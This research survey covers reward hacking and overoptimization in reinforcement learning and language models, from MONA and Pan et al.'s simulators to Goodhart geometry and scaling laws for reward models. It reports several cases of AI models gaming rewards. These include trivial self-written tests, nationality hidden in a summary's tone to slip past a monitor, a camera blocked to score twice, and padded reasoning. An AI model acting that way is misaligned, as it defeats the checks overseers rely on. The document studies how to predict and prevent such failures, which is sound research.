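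The argument carries over only partly to an inaccurate reward. Collecting more data reduces the errors in an estimated model but doesn't fix a faulty scoring rule. At γ = 0 the agent ignores the model and relies completely on the immediate reward, which may be the part that is wrong. In the loop example, it would choose the loop, because the loop gives 1 point immediately and heading for the goal gives none. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line, describing this work as being about overfitting and not misspecified rewards. A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgments is somewhere in between, because some of its mistakes are ordinary estimation errors, which a shorter horizon could plausibly help with.

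### One step at a time, with an overseer's foresight

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It sets the horizon to a single step, which is equivalent to γ = 0, and asks an overseer to make up for the lost foresight. At each step the training procedure favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer may think as far ahead as it likes but must not base its approval on what actually happened after the action.

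MONA targets exploits that need at least two steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later payoff raises the early action's return, so training reinforces the set-up. With MONA, the set-up gets no credit for the payoff unless the overseer approves of the set-up. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive, when choosing an action, to control later states or rewards. A designer can work this out from the training objective alone, before a run starts.

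They tested the idea in three environments. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less proxy reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same rewards and ten random seeds. To leave room for improvement, the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer, which made the setting somewhat artificial.

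In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher and hardly ever triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

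The third, Camera Dropbox, was a 4×4 grid where an agent can push two boxes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect twice the reward. The environment is small enough for value iteration, so Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon from one step to the full 50. With a moderately noisy overseer, very short horizons often left the task unsolved, intermediate ones produced the intended behaviour, and long ones led the agent to block the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, a longer horizon was still safe. The range of safe horizons therefore depends on how many steps the exploit takes, which a designer usually won't know.

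They also trained neural networks in this environment, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the figures from their released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. But the overseer's approval in those runs came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. When Heath used a learned overseer instead, the best run still showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and an agent that can barely do the task has had little chance to hack it. These results therefore don't show whether a learned overseer would remain safe with full training.

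MONA can also fail because it relies on the overseer's foresight. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The hacking came back because the model could earn approval by writing summaries that steered the copy. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit in one step, such as code that looks up the expected test outputs and prints them.

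The restriction that protects against reward hacking also limits capability, because an agent can't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see its merit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a blunder. MONA, they say, would probably not have found it. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think people can still detect and fix most reward hacking.

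Hacking doesn't always increase with the horizon, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which looking one step ahead gives the best possible return, 91, and looking two steps ahead gives −91. In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, because both agents would have earned more reward by taking turns to win at a very low price. The agents tried various ways of colluding, and their rewards rose when they did, but they always went back to competing, as they also did under MONA. The long-horizon objective favoured collusion, but training didn't settle on it, and the researchers suspect problems with the learning setup.

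### When γ is 1

With γ at 1, the usual setting for language models, the sum for an endless loop has no finite value. In practice, a limit on episode length, such as a maximum number of words or tool calls, keeps it finite. With a limit of T steps, looping throughout earns T points and finishing at once still earns 50, so looping earns more when T is above 50. A policy that can track the remaining steps does better than either by looping until it has just enough time to finish, which earns 139 points when the limit is 100 steps. Raising the limit can therefore create the same problem as raising γ, even if nobody thinks of it as changing the objective.

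Short episodes can also replace a low γ. In Camera Dropbox, the neural-network version of MONA kept γ at 1 and made training short-sighted by splitting every rollout into one-step episodes.

A language model that receives a single reward for a correct final answer has no intermediate rewards to collect, so this kind of loop cannot arise. Its reasoning can still grow too long, however. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The models' written reasoning grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy collapsed because many answers were cut off. The share of answers that exceeded the limit then levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the limit acted as a penalty on length.

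To stabilize the length of the model's reasoning, Yeo and colleagues made the reward depend on it. Shorter correct answers earned more, while longer wrong answers were penalized less to encourage the model to keep thinking about problems it hadn't solved. With enough training, the model learned to get the smaller penalty on hard questions by repeating itself, which made its reasoning longer without bringing it any closer to a solution. The researchers responded by penalizing repeated phrases.

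They also gave each kind of reward its own discount factor, with each token counting as a step. The estimated advantage of the token at position t, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected, became

Σₗ Σₘ γₘˡ rₘ,ₜ₊ₗ − V(sₜ),

where m runs over the kinds of reward, l is the number of tokens of delay, and V(sₜ) is the return the model expected from that point. The repetition penalty worked best with a low γ, which places the blame on the repeated tokens themselves. The reward for correctness needed a high one. At γ = 0.99, for instance, a token written 1,000 tokens before the answer would receive 0.004% of the credit for it, so training would barely reinforce the early steps of a long solution. When Yeo and colleagues lowered γ for correctness, the model switched approaches more often, gave up quickly on any that didn't soon lead to an answer, and scored worse.

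The experiment used one 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on mathematics problems, so the best values may well differ elsewhere. Even so, the result means that a loop-or-finish check needs the discount factor for each part of the reward. With γ = 0.99 for everything, looping for ever is worth 100 and finishing straight away is worth 45.2. If the loop's rewards have a γ of 0.9 and the goal keeps 0.99, looping for ever is worth only 10. But the weighted-average rule that held for a single γ no longer applies, and going round the loop once before finishing is worth 45.8, slightly more than finishing straight away.

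## How training time and model size trigger hacking in simulated tasks

The loop-or-finish calculation identifies the best policy under a reward, but an agent may never learn that policy if its network is too small to represent it or training ends before the agent finds it. A weak agent can therefore train on a faulty reward without much harm, even though a stronger agent would exploit the same reward.

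Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to study systematically how training time and model size affect reward hacking in simulated tasks. For each faulty proxy reward, they trained agents of differing capability and compared the proxy reward with the true reward.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

Their traffic simulator mixes cars that an agent controls with cars that imitate human drivers. In the pandemic simulator the agent tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules, and in the diabetes simulator it sets a patient's insulin doses. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the first three but swapped the proxy and true rewards in the diabetes task. In the original, the proxy measured the patient's health risk and the true reward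 was based on the cost of treatment.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxies for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. Others replaced the goal with a related quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One measured speed only near the point where two roads merge.

They varied four things:

- **Model size** is the number of parameters in the agent's network.
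- **Training time** is the number of steps the agent trains for. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalized jerky flying too little, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.
- **Action resolution** is how finely an agent can control its actions. In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of some step. Smaller steps lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.
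- **Observation quality** is how much the agent can see. In the pandemic simulator, testing more of the population lowered the true reward slightly, again with little change in the proxy reward.

For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped sharply and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. They designed the proxies to be faulty, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. There is also less evidence on action resolution and observation quality than on model size, since the evidence for each of the first two comes from a single environment.

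Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. However, a few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

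### The car that stopped merging

The clearest phase transition happened in a simulation of a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, but networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge.

An invented example shows how stopping the ramp cars can raise the average speed. There are 40 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp, and all 42 average 18 metres per second if the ramp cars merge. If the ramp cars stay stopped, the other 40 can drive at 20 metres per second, which raises the average over all 42 cars to 19.05, a gain of about 6%. A three-kilometre trip takes 167 seconds if the ramp cars merge. If they don't, 40 drivers finish in 150 seconds and 2 never arrive, so after an hour the average trip time is already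 314 seconds and still rising.

Suppose three small networks had been trained, each merging more skilfully than the last, with average speeds of 17, 17.5 and 18 metres per second and trip times of 176, 171 and 167 seconds. Any smooth curve through these points predicts that a larger network will have a higher average speed and a shorter trip time. The forecast fails because all three networks merge, so their results contain no information about the payoff from blocking the ramp. More small networks would make the curve more precise but would not add that information.

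The large loss that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in the traffic task came from this same exploit. They didn't vary the size of the network, so their figures show how much damage the exploit does but not the network size at which it appears.

Blocking the ramp scored higher under the proxy regardless of model size. Pan and colleagues could find the size at which agents start blocking it only by training them. They don't offer a formula for that size, and knowing the threshold in the traffic simulator gives no obvious way to calculate one for the pandemic simulator.

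### Two warning signs that often failed

Agents can hack a proxy reward even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 rollouts, once for a policy less than 1% of the way through training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was negative in the merging task. In the other tasks, it was clearly positive early on and remained positive, though lower, after training, yet agents had hacked some of these proxies. A developer can measure the early correlation with little training, but a high value doesn't give much assurance that agents won't hack the proxy.

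They also tried to detect the change after it had happened. Their detectors compared an unknown policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy of moderate ability, and treated a large distance between them as a sign of hacking. Every detector had an AUC below 0.6 on at least one task, which is close to guessing. A large distance is ambiguous because a policy that has become much better at the intended task also acts differently from a mediocre one. The detectors also need the finished policy, so even a perfect one couldn't predict hacking before a run starts.

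### When stronger models hack less

Later work on language models complicates the idea that capability leads to hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in coding agents as the gap between their scores on tests they can see and their scores on held-out tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, tended to have smaller gaps, though even the strongest models had some gap.

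Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, so a stronger model could gain little more proxy reward by cheating. Stronger models did better on the held-out tests because their programs had the underlying structure that those tests were meant to check. On the highway, by contrast, the intended behaviour produced lower speeds than the exploit, so an agent that got better at maximizing speed had to stop merging. The comparison isn't exact, because the *SpecBench* models differ in far more than size and Pan and colleagues trained each set of agents on one proxy.

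*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the amount of reward a model gets from legitimate solutions affects hacking. It describes small language models that stop hacking partway through training, solve problems legitimately for a while and then return to hacking. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did. The researchers also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower.

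The effect of a larger model on hacking depends on whether the added ability makes the exploit or the honest solution easier. A developer can partly check this beforehand by measuring how often the starting model solves the tasks honestly. If it rarely does, training will have few honest solutions to reward instead of hacks.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

More training can also reverse the relation between the two rewards within a single run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that earned points for correct answers, but also for searching a lot, citing sources and using the right format. By step 1,000 its training reward was about 0.50, but the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. *What Broke & Why* dates the lasting split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302. Doubling the maximum length of the model's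 output didn't prevent another collapse, which suggested that the reward was the cause.

This pattern is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They treat each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. In a finite environment, the points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces, and every corner is a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Return is linear in visit counts, so each reward has one direction in which its return rises fastest.

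Training on a proxy roughly means moving in the proxy reward's direction. Inside the solid, the path can go straight in that direction, which also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face of the solid and has to turn. It then follows the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy return fastest, which may lower the true return.

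The simplest case is a single choice among three actions, where the solid is a flat triangle and its faces are the triangle's edges. Action 3 is at the top, action 1 at the bottom left and action 2 at the bottom right. The proxy rewards for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and 0, while the true rewards are 1, 3 and 0. Training starts in the middle, where each action has a probability of one third. The steepest path runs down and slightly to the left, away from action 3, until it reaches the bottom edge, then follows that edge left to action 1.

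| Point on the path | Probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Proxy return | True return if rewards are 1, 3, 0 | True return if rewards are 3, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Bottom edge | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 2.60 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Corner | 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

As the policy moves down to the edge, it stops using a worthless action, and both the proxy return and the true return rise. Along the edge, it replaces action 2 with action 1. Each replacement gains one point of proxy reward but loses two points of true reward, and the true return ends lower than it started.

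The last column uses a different true reward, which also makes an angle of 60° with the proxy. Its true return is the same at every point on the way down, but then rises to 3. The true-return curve from the first part of the run therefore doesn't show whether the return is about to rise or fall. The proxy return keeps rising in both cases.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on the steepest path, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. The path therefore turns further and further away from the proxy's direction. Each turn adds to the risk that the path will also point away from the true reward's direction, which would make the true reward fall. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

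The account explains how a smooth increase in training can produce an abrupt change in true reward. It doesn't explain the phase transitions that occur as model size increases, because it follows one agent along a path, and a larger network is a different agent. A small network may be unable to reach some parts of the solid.

### How often the fall occurred

To test how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues calculated the policies that result from different strengths of regularization, α. They defined optimization pressure as e^(−α) rather than as the number of training steps. At a pressure near 0, the policy acts almost at random, and near 1, it almost always takes the action with the most proxy reward.

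They did this in two ways. The first adds to the reward α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The second gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best proxy return available after taking that action. For a single choice, such as the triangle, the two methods are the same. They also match the formula for a KL penalty, with α in place of λ and a reference policy that chooses at random.

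In the triangle with true rewards of 1, 3 and 0, the true return under this method peaks at about 1.54 at a pressure of 0.18, then falls to 1.01 by a pressure of 0.82. The peak is below the 1.80 in the table because these policies always keep some probability on action 3, so their path curves before reaching the edge. A developer who knew that the peak was at a pressure of 0.18 still wouldn't know at which training step to expect it.

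The main experiment covered 30,400 cases in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. For each environment, the researchers drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases.

That figure counts a fall of any size, and most falls were small. It also depends on the researchers' random selection of reward functions, which a commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* called "an extremely dubious assumption". The objection is reasonable. A designer's proxy is usually much closer to the goal than a random mixture, but its errors may be concentrated in the places that training will reach.

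Karwowski and colleagues then varied one property at a time to see which ones went with larger falls. These results bear directly on prediction, since a designer could know most of these properties before a run:

- The distance between the proxy and the true reward had a correlation of 0.29 with the size of the fall. A closer proxy also tended to have a later peak.
- The discount factor had a correlation of 0.07. The average fall grew from about 0.3% of the range of possible true returns at γ near 0 to about 1% at γ near 1.
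- The share of zero rewards had a correlation of −0.09, and the number of actions −0.06.
- The number of states had no significant effect.

Several of these correlations are statistically reliable but of little use for forecasting a single run. The distance between the rewards has the strongest correlation with the size of the fall, yet it accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The discount factor accounts for about half a percent, although it can determine the outcome in a particular environment, such as the one with the loop.

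### A rule for when to stop

If nobody knows the true reward, the safest course is to stop before a turn that could lower it. The rule that Karwowski and colleagues derive needs an upper bound, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × steepest rate.

Distance is the straight-line distance between the two policies' visit counts. The steepest rate is the proxy gain per unit of distance when no face blocks the path. In terms of angles, training stops once θ plus the angle between the path and the proxy's direction exceeds 90°, because the path could then point away from the true reward.

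In the triangle, the proxy rises at the steepest rate, 2.16, until the path reaches the bottom edge. Along the edge it rises at 0.71, or 0.33 times the steepest rate. With θ = 60°, sin θ is 0.87, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is 1.80. It would stop there for any θ above about 19°. If the designer had wrongly set θ to 15°, sin θ would be 0.26, so training would continue and the true return would fall to 1.

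When the bound is correct, the true return can't fall at any point before the stop, for any true reward within the angle θ. If the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks throughout training, as it does on the steepest path, the rule also picks the policy on that path with the best worst-case true return. If the gain doesn't shrink steadily, the rule is still safe but may stop too soon. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return.

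Stopping early gives up the true reward that further training would have earned. If the true rewards in the triangle are 3, 0 and 1, the rule still stops at 1.80 and gives up the remaining 1.20, or 40% of the possible return. Losses in the experiments were similar in the harder environments. The table gives the percentage of true reward lost when policies were trained with the entropy bonus.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
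|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random environment | 10% | 0.1% |

In some cases the loss was negative, meaning that stopping early earned more true reward than training to the end. This wasn't typical, even among cases where a fall would have occurred. According to a line that Karwowski and colleagues fitted to the cases with a fall, stopping early earned more true reward on average only if the fall was larger than about 21% of the range of possible true returns. They recommend the method for situations where avoiding a fall is essential. In these environments, a developer who cares about average results would usually have done better by training to the end.

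The rule counts as a prediction only in a small environment, where a designer who knows θ can calculate the whole path and the stopping point before training. In a larger one, the solid can have an enormous number of corners, since even 20 states with 3 actions in each give about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Someone then has to estimate the visit counts from rollouts as the policy changes, so the rule becomes a way to monitor a run already under way.

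### Where the angle would come from

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward or, for a learned reward, from the amount of data used to learn it. In another comment on the Alignment Forum, a reader objected that this misses the main problem, because Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". The reader's example is the British bounty on dead snakes, which people collected by farming snakes. After that, the number of dead snakes no longer even roughly measured what the British wanted.

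The geometry does allow this kind of failure. Suppose a one-step task has 10,000 actions, whose true rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy matches the true reward on every action except one, to which it assigns 10 although the true reward is 0. That action is the proxy's optimum, while the best action has a true reward of about 4. Yet the angle between the two rewards is only 5.7°, so a designer who set θ to 6° would have the full guarantee.

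That 6° is hard to find. An expert who judged 100 randomly chosen actions would have a 99% chance of missing the faulty one and would conclude that the angle θ was zero, in which case the rule never stops training. So the objection is wrong about what the theorem covers but right about where it would fail in practice. The bound has to include errors in behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

Knowing more about the true reward can make the worst case less severe. Liu and colleagues, who use a correlation where this rule uses an angle, also consider designers who know which features matter but not how to weight them. Their method then trains against the worst set of weights, which designers can inspect to see what the policy is vulnerable to. Karwowski and colleagues propose getting the missing information during the run. Whenever the stopping rule applies, training pauses until someone supplies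 a more accurate proxy with a smaller bound. They prove that this reaches the best policy under the true reward if the bound eventually shrinks to zero, but they didn't test it with human judgments.

Another doubt raised on the forum was whether training a language model resembles steepest ascent through visit counts. Steepest ascent can raise the probability of a rare action as fast as that of a common one, whereas a language model has to sample an action before training can reinforce it. This difference can change both the timing and the size of a fall in true return. For example, the earlier triangle with true rewards of 1, 3 and 0 could start with action 1 at a probability of 0.1% and the other two actions sharing the rest equally. If each update multiplies an action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its proxy reward, the policy first shifts from action 3 to action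 2, and the true return climbs to about 2.9. Action 1 becomes common enough to take over only after that, and the true return then drops to 1.

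## Laws for where true reward peaks under optimization

To use the stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues derived, a developer must know a limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward, and developers rarely do. A more empirical approach is to measure how true reward rises and falls in many experiments and look for a formula that fits the results. If the formula's coefficients change smoothly with something known in advance, such as the size of the reward model, a developer could use old runs to estimate where true reward will peak in a new one.

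### A large model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) looked for such a formula for learned reward models. A reward model is a language model trained on comparisons between answers to give higher scores to the ones people would prefer. Tracing a curve of true reward takes many human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored the results with the 6-billion-parameter model.

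One optimization method was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model. The KL divergence between this selection and the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on. The KL coefficient λ was zero in all but one set of these runs.

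### Two formulas and their peaks

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the measure of optimization pressure. The gain in true reward over the reference policy was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, with different values for each method. In both formulas, α drives the rise and β the eventual fall.

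True reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 and the gain is 1. This is a KL divergence of d² = 4 nats, or choosing from about 147 answers.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1),

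and the gain there simplifies to βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.5. The peak is then at d ≈ 4.48, or about 20 nats, with a gain of about 1.79 standard deviations of true reward. If training continued to d ≈ 12.2, or 148 nats, the whole gain would be gone.

Because the ratio α/β is in an exponent, a small error in either coefficient shifts the peak substantially. The table keeps α at 1 and raises and lowers β by an eighth.

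| β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | Gain if training stops at 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 41.0 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 | 1.46 |

The KL divergence at the peak roughly doubles or halves. But the curve is so flat near the top that a developer who stopped at 20 nats in all three cases would lose at most about 5% of the available gain. An inaccurate forecast of the peak can therefore still be good enough for deciding when to stop.

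Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000, which raised the KL divergence from 6 nats to about 10. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after seeing all the data, so they tested it only by fitting its coefficients to the early part of each curve and extrapolating to the rest. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

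These curves average over many prompts, and results on a single prompt can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Its top answer out of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower true reward than the sponge. Its top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, and this scored higher than the sponge on the "true" reward, which is itself only the large model's score.

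### What changes the coefficients

Larger proxies allowed higher true reward and held up better under heavy optimization. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for every proxy size, while β fell steadily as proxies grew. Someone who has fitted β for several small reward models can therefore extrapolate it to a larger one trained on the same data.

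"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α and β as effects of different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for true reward and noise, so on average half of any proxy gain is a gain in true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Noise of this sort lowers α. The fall in true reward, and therefore β, requires another cause, such as heavy-tailed errors or answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this was true throughout its training data.

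More training data also raised the true reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the true reward, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. True reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. The larger policy started from a higher true reward and gained less from optimization.

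Changing the KL coefficient λ did not measurably change the curve of true reward against KL divergence. A higher λ made a run settle at a lower divergence, much like stopping it early. It also widened the gap between proxy and true reward at a given divergence, because only the proxy reward rose. If this holds elsewhere, λ determines how far along the curve a run goes but not where the peak is, which depends on the reward model. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

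They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of replacing the reward model during training. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, collecting fresh comparisons and training a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which exceeds the single-round gain by βd log k. In the example where true reward peaks at a distance of 4.48, splitting that distance into two rounds would add 1.24, a third round would add another 0.73, and a fourth another 0.52.

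Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as judge. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth under every design they tried. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked far better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains diminished after the third round. This is consistent with the log k term, but the experiment didn't test the formula, and reward models that improve between rounds violate its assumption that β stays fixed.

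### Training without a separate reward model

Some popular methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. One might hope that this would eliminate overoptimization, since there is no reward model to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of the KL coefficient. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell for all three methods, though IPO was less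 prone to this decline. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse.

The reinforcement-learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula, and formulas that fit equally well over the measured range can give different predictions beyond it.

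With DPO, the smallest model overoptimized almost immediately and the largest was the most resistant, whereas Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect. The difference makes sense because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a weaker reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that appear in no comparison. Suppose one comparison in the data ranks answer A above answer B, and another ranks B above A. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B has the lowest possible training loss on these data, but so does one that gives A and B equal, tiny probabilities and puts nearly everything on an answer C that nobody has judged. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at predicting preferences had much relation to the win rate, so a developer could not have found the peak by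 watching them.

### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the formula for data that was missing from the earlier work. If K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, the achievable gain grows roughly like

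√(the smaller of K and log M).

When the budget K is small, the gain grows like d = √K, which matches the early part of the best-of-n curve. Once K passes roughly log M, more optimization brings no gain because the data contain no more information about which answers are best.

They derive this from a simple model. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy picks a suitable answer without knowing any rewards, so it earns μ on average. A better policy can use the M comparisons, which someone chose without knowing the rewards or the prompt. Its gain is at most

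σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

The proof handles the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality about how far a change of policy can shift an average. When the reward has a normal distribution under the reference policy, the inequality becomes

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive number t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

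The limit from the data follows from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons carry no information about other answers, so choosing an answer outside them earns only μ on average. At best, the policy finds the top answer among about 2pM candidates. The best of m independent normal draws lies on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean, which gives the limit. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for the option of choosing an average answer.

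To show that a gain of this order is possible, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair. This reveals the full ranking, so the policy can pick the best answer that suits the prompt. Comparing every pair covers fewer answers, and the guaranteed gain depends on log(p√(2M)) instead of log(1 + 2pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.1, the two logarithms are 4.3 and 11.0, so the theory leaves a wide range for the budget at which the data run out.

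The theorem also doesn't predict a fall in true reward. In its construction, an answer's proxy score is the best possible estimate of its true reward given the comparisons, so average proxy reward equals average true reward for every policy. A KL budget beyond the limit therefore brings no benefit but does no harm. The fall happens because real proxies overrate some answers.

### Testing the data law

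Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each from one fixed language model, and paired the answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using from 600 to all 300,000 of the comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they found the number of samples at which best-of-n gave the highest true reward. They repeated the search for the peak after reweighting the same answers in proportion to e^(proxy reward/λ), which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

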